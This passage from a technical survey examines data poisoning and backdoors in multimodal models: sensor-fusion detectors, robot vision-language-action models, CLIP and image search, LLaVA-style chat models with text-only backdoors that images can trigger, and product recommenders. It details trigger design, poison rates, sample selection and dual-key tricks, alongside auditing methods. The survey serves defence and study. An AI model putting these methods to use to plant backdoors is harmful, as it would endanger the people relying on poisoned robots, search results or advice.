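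These six detectors include newer designs than those in the poisoning experiments, such as two that combine the streams in a shared bird's-eye view. Poisoning studies do not seem to have covered these newer designs yet. BadFusion and MOBA both train on KITTI and attack fusion detectors published between 2019 and 2022. Researchers have so far run similar use-time tests on radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds false radar points, removes real ones or distorts the measured depth, and leaves the camera image unchanged.

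### Adding scores or joining features

All of these detectors join the streams before producing an output. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared early and late fusion on video clips with sound. They used Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of actions that can be recognised from sound as well as from video, and added a trigger and a false label to 10% of the training clips. They trained a video network and a sound network separately. For late fusion, they added the two networks' scores for each action. For early fusion, they trained a new classifier on the joined features of both networks.

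With eight different triggers for video and two for sound, the attack success rates were:

| Stream with the trigger | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63–75% | 98–99.8% |
| Sound only | 71–78% | 92–94% |
| Both | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

An example with invented scores illustrates the gap. A clip shows someone drumming, and the attacker has added a trigger to the sound to make the model answer "accordion".

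| | Drumming | Accordion |
|---|---|---|
| Video network (clean) | 9 | 2 |
| Sound network (poisoned) | 1 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 |

The trigger works on the sound network, which scores "accordion" 5 points above "drumming". The video network scores "drumming" 7 points above "accordion", so the sum is still correct. In another clip, the drummer is half hidden, and the video network gives "drumming" 5 and "accordion" 2. The sums are then 6 for "drumming" and 8 for "accordion", and the attack succeeds. Under this kind of late fusion, the success rate is roughly the share of clips in which the poisoned network's lead for the attacker's class is larger than the clean network's lead for the correct class. If the attacker poisons both networks, both leads are for the attacker's class, and almost every clip is misclassified.

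Early fusion doesn't combine the streams with a fixed sum. Suppose the trigger sets one sound feature, t, to 1, and t is 0 in ordinary clips. The classifier adds w·t to the score for "accordion" and learns w from the data. A value of 5 would not overcome the video's lead of 7, so training on the poisoned clips keeps raising w, perhaps to 10. Clean clips don't lower it, because w·t is 0 in them whatever the value of w. Training therefore makes w large enough for the trigger to outweigh the clean stream.

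On this explanation, the important difference is whether the combining step learned from poisoned data. A late-fusion system that uses a trained classifier instead of the plain sum would probably lose some of its advantage, although Hammoud and colleagues didn't test one.

The sound results also fit the pattern in the camera attacks. On its own, the clean sound network recognised 49% of clips correctly, against 81% for the video network. Backdoors still worked well in the sound network, and under late fusion the sound triggers were slightly more effective than most of the video triggers.

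In this experiment the attacker supplied the encoders. Hammoud and colleagues assume that a customer outsources training and receives finished networks, so the attacker controls much more than a share of the training files. The results apply most directly to a buyer who builds a system from downloaded parts. An attacker who can only add clips to a dataset might be less successful.

Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a defence for a buyer who outsources the most expensive network and trains the others in-house. The buyer gives up some accuracy, because without any poisoning late fusion was correct on 80.3% of clips and early fusion on 84.7%. The attack also still works on two clips out of three, which is serious. More clean streams should help, since their leads add up. With only two streams, a disagreement can show that something is wrong but not which stream to trust. Cheng and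 colleagues raise the same problem for vehicles.

### Robots that combine images, words and joint positions

Since 2025, much of the work on poisoned sensors has moved to robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, often with the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. It learns from recorded demonstrations, with the recorded movements as labels. Most of these models process the streams together, so the evidence from sound and video suggests that poisoning a single stream would be enough for an attack to work.

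In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to drop whatever it was holding when a trigger appeared in its camera image. They altered the images and gripper commands in a few demonstrations, left the instructions authentic, and fine-tuned the open robot model OpenVLA-7B on the result. With 0.31% of demonstrations poisoned, the attack worked in 98.7% to 99.8% of simulated trials, within a twentieth of a second of the trigger's appearance. Without the trigger, the robot kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's task success rate. The attack succeeded far less often when the trigger appeared in a part of the image where it had never been during training.

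Triggers in the instruction were unreliable at such low rates, and putting triggers in both streams brought no consistent gain over images alone. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) is more ambitious, as it is meant to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of chosen movements, and it puts a trigger in both the images and the instruction of every poisoned sample.

A reviewer could easily overlook the joint positions, because they are just a few numbers beside the video. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger and changed the recorded movements to match. The images and instructions stayed authentic. With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, five robot models failed at five real-world tasks about 90% to 98% of the time when the arm started in that position. To activate the backdoor, somebody has to set the arm's position, which a maintenance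 technician does routinely. Defences that work on images had almost no effect, as one would expect when the images are clean.

An attack counts as a success here when the robot fails its task, but robots also fail without an attack. In the real-world tests, the unpoisoned models failed between 0% and 20% of the time, so the backdoor clearly made a difference. In simulation, most attack success rates were between 81% and 90%. On the longest tasks, however, two of the poisoned models failed in 46% and 43% of runs with the trigger, and in 52% and 54% without it. The trigger did not make these models fail more often, but a table of attack success rates still shows a success rate of almost half.

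*BadVLA* (2025) reports success rates above 95% for a backdoor with visual triggers in simulated tasks, but when Guo and colleagues ran the same method on a real arm, it succeeded between 54% and 76% of the time. They attribute the weakness of visual triggers to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which affect a starting position much less. A camera attack on a vehicle would face the same changes, so BadFusion's 90% to 95% on edited images probably overstates how well it would work on a road.

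### What the poison rates imply

The poisoning rates in the driving experiments are high. To alter 15% of a training set, including its labels, an attacker needs the same access as the dataset's publisher, a site that distributes copies, or a contractor who handles both the recordings and the annotations. Placing an object beside a road would not be nearly enough. The attacker in *MOBA* changes a public dataset and releases the altered version. Comparing its hashes with the original publisher's would expose the change.

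The rate may even understate how much data was altered. When Chaturvedi and colleagues raised BadFusion's rate from 15% to 20%, the increase came to 800 samples. Five per cent of KITTI's 3,712 training frames is only 186, so they were probably counting individual cars. Street scenes often contain several cars, so the share of frames with at least one altered car could be well above 15%.

Poisoning at this rate should be easy to find by hand. If 15% of records are poisoned, a random sample of 19 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.85^19 ≈ 0.95). A reviewer who draws the labelled boxes over the LiDAR points would see that some boxes are far too small for the car. BadFusion's results also depend on which records are poisoned. With the same trigger and rate but different records poisoned, attack success on MVX-Net fell to 61% and precision on clean data to 40%.

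The BadFusion experiments cover only 15% and 20%, but 15% is not a minimum, since MOBA succeeded 65% of the time on a fusion model at 5%. Checking the boxes would not catch every attack either. *Mirage* (2026) presents a backdoor for LiDAR detectors that uses poisoned records with correct-looking labels.

Attacks that poison very little data sometimes require the attacker to have greater access. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data and made a robot follow the attacker's chosen movements in 86.4% of trials, while it still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks. But their method learns the clean and the planted behaviour separately and then merges them, which requires control of the fine-tuning as well as the data.

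The *DropVLA* attack needs no such control, and its poisoning rate is the lowest of all. Its training set had 432 demonstrations, so 0.31% is one or two of them. Each demonstration contains about 120 frames, so even one can supply dozens of poisoned training examples. Robot owners often fine-tune on small collections like this, where a single contributor could plausibly provide a whole demonstration, including its movements. Spot checks offer little protection against one bad demonstration, because a reviewer would have to look at 411 of the 432 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

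## How changes to only the images or only the text mislead image-text models

In most of the sensor experiments, the attacker had to falsify a label as well as a data stream. CLIP and similar models use the caption as the label, so anyone who controls either the image or the caption in a training pair also controls what the model learns about the other.

### What a false pair does during training

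For a batch of N pairs, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by a constant that sharpens the differences. CLIP turns these scores into probabilities:

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_iN))

Here p_ij is the model's probability that caption j belongs to image i. The loss for image i is −log p_ii, which is small when the model assigns most of the probability to the right caption. The loss for each caption is calculated the same way from the probability of the right image, and training minimises the average of the image and caption losses.

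Leaving out constants, each training step moves the embedding of image i in this direction:

(1 − p_ii) × own caption − sum of p_ij × caption j, over all other captions in the batch

The factor 1 − p_ii explains why a few false pairs can have a large effect. Suppose an attacker pairs a photo of an aeroplane with the caption "sheep in a field", and the same batch contains "jet on a runway", the caption of another photo. For the aeroplane photo, a partly trained model might give the sheep caption a probability of 0.01 and the jet caption 0.90. Training then moves the photo towards the sheep caption with a weight of 0.99 and away from the jet caption with a weight of 0.90. In an authentic pair with a probability of 0.90, the image moves towards its caption with a weight of only 0.10. Training makes the largest changes for the pairs that the model matches worst, and false pairs are usually among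 them.

The caption half of the loss moves the sheep caption towards the aeroplane photo and away from any photos of sheep in the batch. Because each encoder uses the same parameters for all its inputs, these changes carry over to similar photos and similar captions. Training on authentic pairs counteracts these changes, so the outcome depends partly on how many of those pairs involve the same subjects.

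### A few pairs among millions

Carlini and Terzis (2021) published the first attacks of this kind in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. In the simplest one, they paired a chosen image with several captions about something else, such as basketball, and added the pairs to the training data. This is re-pairing, since only the match between image and caption is false. They used the trained model as a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with a sentence for each class ("a photo of a cat") and picks the class whose sentence is closest.

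The attacker wants training to move the image's embedding, but moving the captions' embeddings instead would also lower the loss. Carlini and Terzis therefore varied the captions, so that the model can fit the false pairs by moving one image embedding rather than the embedding of every caption. The authentic pairs probably also help the attacker, because many real basketball photos keep the embeddings of basketball captions where they are.

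Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on the Conceptual Captions dataset with three false pairs among its 3 million image-text pairs, a poison rate of 0.0001%. The models gave the target image the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. Each model went through the data 30 times during training, so it processed false pairs 90 times among 90 million pairs in total.

They also tried a dataset of 15 million pairs and describe it as not much harder to poison. That seems to understate the difference. Fifteen false pairs succeeded 20% of the time, half the success rate on the smaller dataset with five times as many false pairs, so the larger dataset did offer some protection.

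Their backdoor attack alters the images as well as the pairing. They added a small patch to 300 different images, 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, and gave them captions about the target class. The trained model then put about half of the test images with the patch into that class. The patch dominated the embedding. Two unrelated images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both had the patch.

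With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past a million pairs. The number of poisoned samples can therefore matter more than their share, so an auditor can't assume a dataset is safe because that share is tiny. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked on some with 5 million and worked consistently at 30 million. These models are all small by current standards, so the expired-domain experiment on LAION-400M, which used the same kind of false pair, is better evidence that the method works at a larger scale.

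A trigger can be a concept that already appears in some ordinary photos, rather than something the attacker adds. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the attacker selects photos that contain such a concept and changes only their labels. However, the attacker in this study controls the whole training process, which is far more access than someone adding pairs to a web dataset would have.

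### Poisoning image search

Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder but confirmed that the text encoder was also vulnerable. Yang and colleagues studied both encoders through image search, where a user types a description and the model returns the images whose embeddings are closest to it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on two collections of captioned photos, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO, and tried three attacks. The first links the captions of a whole class to a single photo. The second links them to photos of a different class, including photos the model has never processed. The third creates two of these class-to-class links at once.

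The table shows how often the attacker's images appeared in the first ten results. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the same searches with randomly chosen captions.

| False link | Dataset | Poison rate | Random captions | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep captions to one aeroplane photo | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.08% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Boat captions to one dog photo | COCO | 0.24% | 3.6% | 78.4% |
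| Sheep captions to aeroplane photos | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.08% | 20.0% | 93.6% |
| Boat captions to dog photos | COCO | 0.24% | 11.6% | 51.6% |
| Sheep to aeroplane, and sofa to bird | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.16% | 21.6% and 20.8% | 97.6% and 55.2% |
| Boat to dog, and zebra to train | COCO | 0.52% | 12.0% and 3.2% | 60.4% and 51.6% |

Ordinary searches worked about as well after poisoning as before. On Flickr-PASCAL, the right image was among the first ten results 97.1% of the time with a clean model and at least 95.4% of the time with the poisoned ones.

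An attacker can get a picture into the first ten search results much more easily than into first place. In the class-to-class attack on COCO, a dog photo came first in only 1.2% of searches for boats. Such an attack is still enough to put an unpleasant picture on the first page of results, but it would rarely replace the right answer.

The effect also carried over to other data. After fine-tuning on a poisoned version of Visual Genome, a third dataset, a model returned aeroplanes in the first five results for 88.0% of sheep searches on Flickr-PASCAL, compared with 17.6% for random captions.

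When Yang and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 classes in Flickr-PASCAL, links to photos of people were the hardest to plant. Many photos from other classes also show people, for example sitting on chairs or in front of a monitor, and their captions correctly describe those people. The dataset therefore contained more correct pairs to counteract the attacker's than the class labels suggest.

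### Which encoder changes more

Yang and colleagues compared the embeddings from clean and poisoned models and found that the image embeddings had moved further than the text embeddings on both datasets. This could suggest that the attack depends mainly on the image encoder. To check, they repeated the class-to-class attack with one encoder frozen, so that training did not change its parameters.

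In the table, "best rank" is the average position of the highest-placed target image, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Encoders that training can change | Flickr-PASCAL: first / top ten / best rank | COCO: first / top ten / best rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% / 93.6% / 2.2 | 1.2% / 51.6% / 15.3 |
| Image only | 20.0% / 92.0% / 3.0 | 0.8% / 46.0% / 17.6 |
| Text only | 25.6% / 91.2% / 3.5 | 3.2% / 50.0% / 23.2 |
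| Neither | 0% / 3.2% / 47.9 | 0.4% / 14.0% / 126.7 |

Changing either encoder alone is almost as effective as changing both. Changing only the image encoder gave the target images a better average rank, while changing only the text encoder ranked them first more often. These differences are small, and neither encoder is clearly weaker. The distance an embedding moves is evidently a poor guide to how much it contributes to the attack.

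These results are consistent with Carlini and Terzis. Their attack paired one image with many captions, which made the image's embedding easier to move than the captions' embeddings. The class-to-class attack uses many images and many captions, so neither set of embeddings is clearly easier to move.

Many builders freeze the image encoder to save computing power. The "text only" row shows that this wouldn't have stopped the attack, because training can still move the caption embeddings towards the image embeddings. An auditor who compares only the image embeddings of two models could miss this change.

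### When the text matches the picture

All the attacks so far leave a mismatch that a person could notice. Shadowcast, the clean-label attack described earlier, avoids this by changing the pixels slightly.

Let x_d be a photo of the concept that the attacker wants the model to talk about (Biden, in the earlier example), x_o a photo of the concept that it should misdescribe (Trump), and F the image encoder. The poisoned image x_p solves this problem:

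make the distance between F(x_p) and F(x_o) as small as possible, while no pixel value in x_p differs from x_d by more than 8/255

The limit is about 3% of the brightness range, too little for most people to notice. In re-pairing, training moves the embeddings, but here the attacker moves the embedding before training begins, so the language model only has to learn which words go with it.

Xu and colleagues tested this mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They froze its image encoder, as developers usually do at this stage of training. Freezing probably helps the attacker, because embeddings the attacker calculates in advance stay accurate throughout training.

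Two of the four tasks tested swap one label for another: Trump for Biden, and a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light. The other two, called persuasion attacks, make the model describe junk food as healthy and nutritious, or video games as good for children's physical health. The training texts for the junk-food attack accurately describe healthy meals, so someone checking them for misinformation would find nothing to correct, even though the poisoned model then gives bad advice about foods such as burgers. Human raters found the poisoned models' answers coherent.

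As few as 50 poisoned samples were effective, a poison rate of about 1.4% relative to the 3,500 clean training pairs. This rate is thousands of times higher than the lowest rates for CLIP, but 50 samples is still a small number, and such fine-tuning sets often have only a few thousand items. A general set of that size probably also contains few authentic photos of Trump to counteract the poison.

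The attacker needs the image encoder or a reasonable substitute for it. Many models use public encoders, and poisoned images made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also worked on LLaVA-1.5. The attack still worked after image compression and with the random crops and colour changes that developers apply during training. Making one poisoned image took 86 seconds on average, so 50 would take a little over an hour.

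The published success rates may understate what a careful attacker could achieve, because most studies choose which concepts and samples to poison more or less arbitrarily. In 2025, *MP-Nav* introduced a method that selects pairs of concepts that are already similar, then picks the samples whose effect is least likely to disappear among the clean data. The study reports that this significantly strengthened both Shadowcast and AtoB, a re-pairing attack that links one class to another, while the models still performed well on ordinary tasks.

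This fits how the model is trained, because it needs only a small change to confuse two concepts that are close together in the embedding space. People are also most likely to mix up similar concepts, such as the two medicines in the study's example. A buyer who tests for planted confusions should therefore start with pairs that look alike and would be harmful to confuse, rather than pairs like sheep and aeroplanes, which make a clear demonstration but are less likely targets.

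### Text poisoning that images can activate

An attacker can poison an image-text chat model using only text. *Under the Skin* fine-tuned 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families on text alone, leaving their image encoders unchanged. The poisoned texts taught the models to respond to a trigger in one of four ways: refusing to answer, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests or calling every film review negative.

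Although the models had learned these behaviours without any pictures, the text trigger usually still worked when a picture was present. *Under the Skin* tested four text triggers each for refusals and insults, using ordinary photos from COCO and a request to describe the image. Of the 103 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour that gave a usable result, the trigger worked at least 99% of the time in 96. However, this required a lot of poison. The fine-tuning data consisted of clean prompts and poisoned versions of the same prompts, so presumably about half of it was poisoned.

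In 28 of 102 combinations, the backdoored model also showed the planted behaviour more than half the time when given an ordinary photo and no trigger. For instance, all four versions of the 14-billion-parameter InternVL-3 with a refusal backdoor refused to describe any of the photos. Anyone who tried the model on a few pictures would notice this, though a tester who used only text might not.

An image can trigger a text backdoor even if no training images were poisoned, because most chat models process image and word vectors in one sequence. The backdoor activates when the language model receives the vector of its trigger word, and part of an image that produces a similar vector may activate it too.

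To measure this, the researchers replaced 10% of the vectors from each COCO photo with the trigger's vector. The planted behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more frequent in 32 of the 102 combinations, or 32 of 74 after excluding the 28 that already showed it most of the time without a trigger. The results depended heavily on which text trigger the model had learned. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, 63% and 11.5% for three of the four refusal backdoors and stayed at 0% for the fourth.

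The paper reports an improvement of up to 330% over the original trigger. That figure appears to come from one combination on the same Gemma model, where the text trigger worked only 18.5% of the time and the vectors in the image worked 61.5% of the time. Images were more reliable there mainly because the text trigger was so weak.

Replacing vectors inside the model is a laboratory test. A real attacker has to find an image whose pixels produce the right vectors, which proved much harder. *Under the Skin* tried this on eight poisoned models with 100 photos each. The search succeeded on all 100 photos for one model, 83 and 48 for two others, and only 4 for each of two more. For the remaining three models, it found no working image within the limit of 500 attempts per photo.

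The attacker also needs the model's weights and must know the text trigger and the behaviour it produces. Whoever planted the backdoor in an open model could have all of this, but an outsider who uses a commercial service is unlikely to. Someone with the weights can often find an image that misleads an unpoisoned model too, so these success rates don't show how much of the effect is due to the backdoor.

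Even so, the result weakens the defence of blocking a known text trigger in users' messages. A company may think this solves the problem, particularly if its records show that every training image was authentic, but on some models uploaded pictures could still trigger the same behaviour.

A model's design may affect whether these attacks work. Llama 3.2, which the researchers tested separately, keeps image vectors separate from word vectors instead of mixing them in one sequence, and its language model draws on the image through cross-attention. Replacing up to 90% of its image vectors had no effect, although two text triggers for refusals worked every time. This is only one model, and an attacker could try another method.

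### When the other stream limits the damage

Single-stream attacks look less dangerous in a study of a product recommender. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attack VIP5, a recommender in which a language model receives product images, descriptions and each customer's history and predicts what the customer will want next. The attacker controls a small share of the customer accounts and tries to get a chosen product into other customers' recommendations.

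The table shows how many of the other customers had the product among their top 20 recommendations. Without an attack, the figure was zero.

| What the attacker changes | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, best of four attacks | 5.7% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Images only, best of two attacks | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| Text, images and customer histories (VenomRec) | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |

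Guan and colleagues conclude that if only the picture or only the description is altered and the two conflict, the unaltered one keeps the combined representation close to the truth. VenomRec avoids this by changing both in the same direction. It finds the region of the embedding space where popular products of the same type lie, then adjusts the image and the text in turn until the product moves there.

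The protection is only partial. An attack on images alone still reached almost a third of customers on the toys dataset, which would be well worth the effort for a dishonest seller.

The table also makes coordination look more important than it is, because VenomRec changes the customer histories too. Guan and colleagues separated these effects on the clothing dataset by adding one element at a time:

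| Elements of the attack | Customers reached |
|---|---|
| False histories only | 26.7% |
| Histories and images | 41.7% |
| Histories, images and text, changed independently | 56.2% |
| Histories, images and text, changed together | 71.7% |

False histories alone, with authentic pictures and descriptions, reached more than twice as many customers as the best single-stream attack on this dataset. Changing the images, changing the text and coordinating the two changes then each added about 15 percentage points. Altering only one stream was therefore still useful to an attacker who could also falsify the histories.

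These percentages may not hold in a real shop. VIP5 works with image features that the researchers extracted in advance, and the attack modifies those features directly. A seller can upload only a picture, and would have to find pixels that produce the same features. The results also depend heavily on the share of accounts the attacker controls. On the clothing dataset, an attacker with 0.05% of accounts got the product into the top five for about 3% of customers, while one with 0.7% did so for 85%.

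The anchor helps in VIP5 because the image and the description are both inputs, and the label is the customer's next choice. An attacker who changes only the picture leaves the description and the label intact. In contrastive training, the caption is the label, so after a re-pairing attack nothing in the pair can correct the error. Shadowcast keeps the text accurate for the visible picture, but the model receives only the shifted embedding, not the picture as a person sees it. The false histories in VenomRec act as false labels, which is probably why they had more effect on their own than any change to the pictures or the words.

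## Measuring which stream a backdoor works through

The stream that best carries a backdoor differs from model to model. In the product recommender, altered pictures did more damage than altered descriptions, while the chat models in *Under the Skin* learned their backdoors from text alone. A builder or auditor can find out for a particular model by planting a harmless backdoor in a pilot version and testing every combination of triggered and clean streams:

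1. Choose a behaviour that does no harm and that the model would never show otherwise, such as answering with one fixed, irrelevant word. Choose a trigger for each stream.
2. Train one pilot for each stream, with a trigger in that stream only. Train another with triggers in all the streams, and one on clean data.
3. Test every pilot on the same inputs in all 2^K conditions, where K is the number of streams. For images and text, these are no trigger, the image trigger, the text trigger, and both.
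4. Repeat this at several poison rates and with different random choices of which records to poison.

A pilot with the trigger in one stream tests whether someone who can write only to that stream could plant a backdoor. A pilot with triggers in every stream tests which trigger the model relies on when it could learn any of them. The results can be very different, so a tester needs both pilots. Whether a pilot uses false labels should also depend on the inventory. If the people who can write to a stream can't change the labels, a pilot with false labels overstates what they could do.

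The procedure suits models that combine several inputs into one output. For CLIP, where one stream acts as the label, the nearest equivalent is to freeze one encoder at a time, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Question answering and speech recognition

Han and colleagues ran most of these tests on two kinds of model. For question answering, they used VQAv2, a dataset with about 443,000 training questions on 118,000 images. The triggers were an extra word in the question and a coloured patch in the image. The table gives the attack success rates of five models, each tested with the trigger or pair of triggers it was trained on.

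| Model | 0.01% poisoned: image / question / both | 0.1% poisoned: image / question / both |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 0% / 99.9% / 99.8% | 0.5% / 100% / 100% |
| MFB | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 99.7% / 99.8% |
| BAN 4 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 99.7% / 99.8% |
| MCAN | 0% / 80.2% / 82.3% | 0% / 100% / 99.9% |
| MMNasNet | 0% / 98.8% / 98.9% | 0% / 100% / 100% |

The backdoor works almost entirely through the question. Even with 1% of the samples poisoned, the image trigger worked 49.7% of the time on BUTD and never on the other four models. Testing only one poison rate can be misleading. For example, MFB and BAN 4 learned no backdoor with about 44 poisoned samples, but both learned one almost perfectly with about 443.

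When Han and colleagues trained BUTD with both the image trigger and the question trigger in 1% of the samples, the model learned the question trigger instead of the image trigger. The image trigger had no effect when tested alone, although it had worked about half the time when it was the only trigger used in training.

On this task the question also contributes most to ordinary accuracy. Speech recognition is different. Han and colleagues poisoned a model that transcribes speech from sound and lip movements, using LRS2, a dataset of 45,839 training clips. Sound matters most for the model's normal accuracy. These are average success rates over ten runs, again with a separate model for each trigger:

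| Poison rate | Sound trigger | Video trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57.9% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.1% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.2% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.5% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

At the lowest rate, which is only 23 clips, altering the video was far more effective than altering the sound. A company that protected the more useful stream first would have left the easier route open. At higher rates the two streams were about equally exposed. (Another table in the paper gives 88.2% instead of 91.2% for both triggers at 0.05%, in which case the sound trigger added nothing to the video trigger.)

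Altering both streams has a slight disadvantage at 0.1% as well as at 0.2%. Han and colleagues attribute this to competition between the streams during training. The gaps are at most 1.5 percentage points, or about 16 of the roughly 1,082 test clips.

A third experiment is better evidence for competition. A model had to use the text and image of 9,601 social-media posts about natural disasters to classify each post as informative or not. With 0.5% to 2% of the posts poisoned, the image trigger succeeded 90% to 98% of the time, and adding a text trigger reduced this by 4 to 7 percentage points. The absolute rates are less meaningful here because the model has only two answers, and the attack counts as a success when the model calls an informative post uninformative, which an unpoisoned model would sometimes do too.

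Han and colleagues also looked for the smallest attack that would work. They scored each candidate sample by its gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. A sample scored highly if its gradient was large and pointed in the average direction of the backdoor. They then repeatedly replaced low-scoring samples with new ones.

Careful selection of samples produced the 22-sample attack on question answering already described, and one on speech that used 23 of the 45,839 clips and succeeded more than 93% of the time. The detailed results for question answering start at about 27 samples, where the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time. Careful selection helped only modestly, since random samples at the same rates succeeded 88.2% of the time for question answering and 91.2% for speech. An attacker who could choose from only a fifth of the data still succeeded 85.4%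 of the time for question answering and 93.5% for speech, so a company that combines data from several suppliers is exposed to each of them.

When the search could also choose which streams to alter in each question-answering sample, it picked the question alone for 77.8% of the samples and both the question and the image for the rest.

### Two measures for one model

The success rates in these tables come from separate models. To learn how one backdoored model uses its streams, a tester has to run that model in all four conditions and summarise the results. *When One Modality Rules Them All* introduces two measures for summarising them.

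Let v(S) be the strength of the backdoor's effect when the streams in the set S contain their triggers. The first measure, Trigger Modality Attribution, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The tester adds the triggers one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one increases the effect when its turn comes, and averages the increases. With an image and a text there are only two orders:

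image share = ½ × [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(text)]

text share = ½ × [v(text) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(image)]

The shares add up to v(both) − v(none), the backdoor's whole effect, so they are not percentages and need not add up to 1.

The second measure, Cross-Trigger Interaction, compares the effect of both triggers with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

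A positive value means the triggers have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If the value is negative, they overlap or interfere with each other.

*When One Modality Rules Them All* applies these measures to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The researchers fine-tuned it on celebrity photos to produce a picture of a cat when it received a trigger. They tried three poison rates and three pairs of triggers, each made up of an image trigger and a text trigger. In half of the set-ups, every poisoned record had both triggers. In the other half, a third of the poisoned records had only the image trigger, a third had only the text trigger, and a third had both.

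The text trigger dominated in all 18 set-ups. Its share ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, compared with 0.004 to 0.14 for the image trigger, and the interaction ranged from −0.006 to −0.22. In this experiment v is the output's CLIP similarity to the attacker's picture minus its CLIP similarity to the correct one, so a text share of 1.00 doesn't mean a 100% success rate. Divided by the total, the text shares come to between 84% and more than 99% of the backdoor's effect.

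The image triggers also worked when the researchers planted them alone, but only 61% to 78% of the time, against 99.6% for the text triggers. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so training reaches a low loss through the text trigger, and learning the image trigger would reduce it little further. The design of the experiment may also have favoured text. For clean records, the correct output was the input photo, so the model could do its ordinary task without using the text, and nothing else in training competed with the text trigger.

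The negative interactions seem to occur because the two triggers work on overlapping sets of photos. In the paper's illustrated examples, the image trigger worked only on photos where the text trigger also worked, so it added no new successes.

### The measures applied to success rates

Success rates can also serve as v, so both measures can be applied to Han and colleagues' models. Neither paper contains the calculation below, which assumes v(none) is zero, meaning the model never shows the planted behaviour without a trigger.

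For question answering, the BUTD model trained with both triggers at a poison rate of 0.01% had success rates of 0 with the image trigger, 0.997 with the question trigger and 0.998 with both:

question share = ½ × 0.997 + ½ × (0.998 − 0) ≈ 0.997

image share = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.998 − 0.997) ≈ 0.0005

interaction = 0.998 − 0 − 0.997 ≈ 0.001

The question has almost the whole share, and the triggers barely interact. Here the measures only confirm what the success rates already make obvious. They are more useful for speech recognition:

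| Triggers in the poisoned clips | Poison rate | Sound alone | Video alone | Both | Sound share | Video share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in every clip | 0.05% | 0 | 0.735 | 0.912 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Both in every clip | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.659 | 0.932 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Both in every clip | 0.2% | 0.025 | 0.207 | 0.939 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Both in every clip | 0.5% | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.958 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
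| Random mix of sound, video and both | 0.5% | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.96 |

With 23 poisoned clips, the video trigger alone accounts for most of the attack's success. With about 229 clips, the sound trigger alone succeeds 6.5% of the time and the video trigger alone 0.7%, but the two together succeed 96% of the time. A tester who tried each trigger only separately might well conclude that the model had no working backdoor.

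Han and colleagues interpret the video trigger's decline as one stream suppressing the other. That doesn't fit the 0.5% model very well, because the sound trigger fails there too. A simpler interpretation is that, with more examples, the model learned the combination of triggers that all the poisoned clips shared.

The last two rows show that the shares alone don't reveal whether a backdoor needs both triggers. Both models have the same poison rate and almost the same shares, with each stream responsible for about half the effect. Only the interaction distinguishes them. It is 0.89 in the first model, where neither trigger works alone, and −0.96 in the second, where either does. An operator who reliably blocked triggers in the sound would therefore disable the first backdoor but leave the second fully working through the video.

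A strong attack can also have a strongly negative interaction, because a success rate can't exceed 1. If two triggers each work 95% of the time alone, the interaction is at most 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.9.

### Backdoors that need both triggers

An attacker may want a backdoor that needs two triggers, because users are much less likely to set it off by accident. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues built one in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021). They found that if every poisoned record has both triggers, the model usually learns to respond to the question trigger alone. Responding to that trigger alone fits all the poisoned records, so training doesn't push the model to require the second trigger too, especially if the second is harder to learn.

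To prevent this, they divided the poisoned records into three equal groups. One group had both triggers and the false answer. The other two each had only one trigger and kept the correct answer, so a model that responded to a single trigger would get those records wrong. This also makes the poison harder to find by checking labels, since two-thirds of the altered records have the correct answer.

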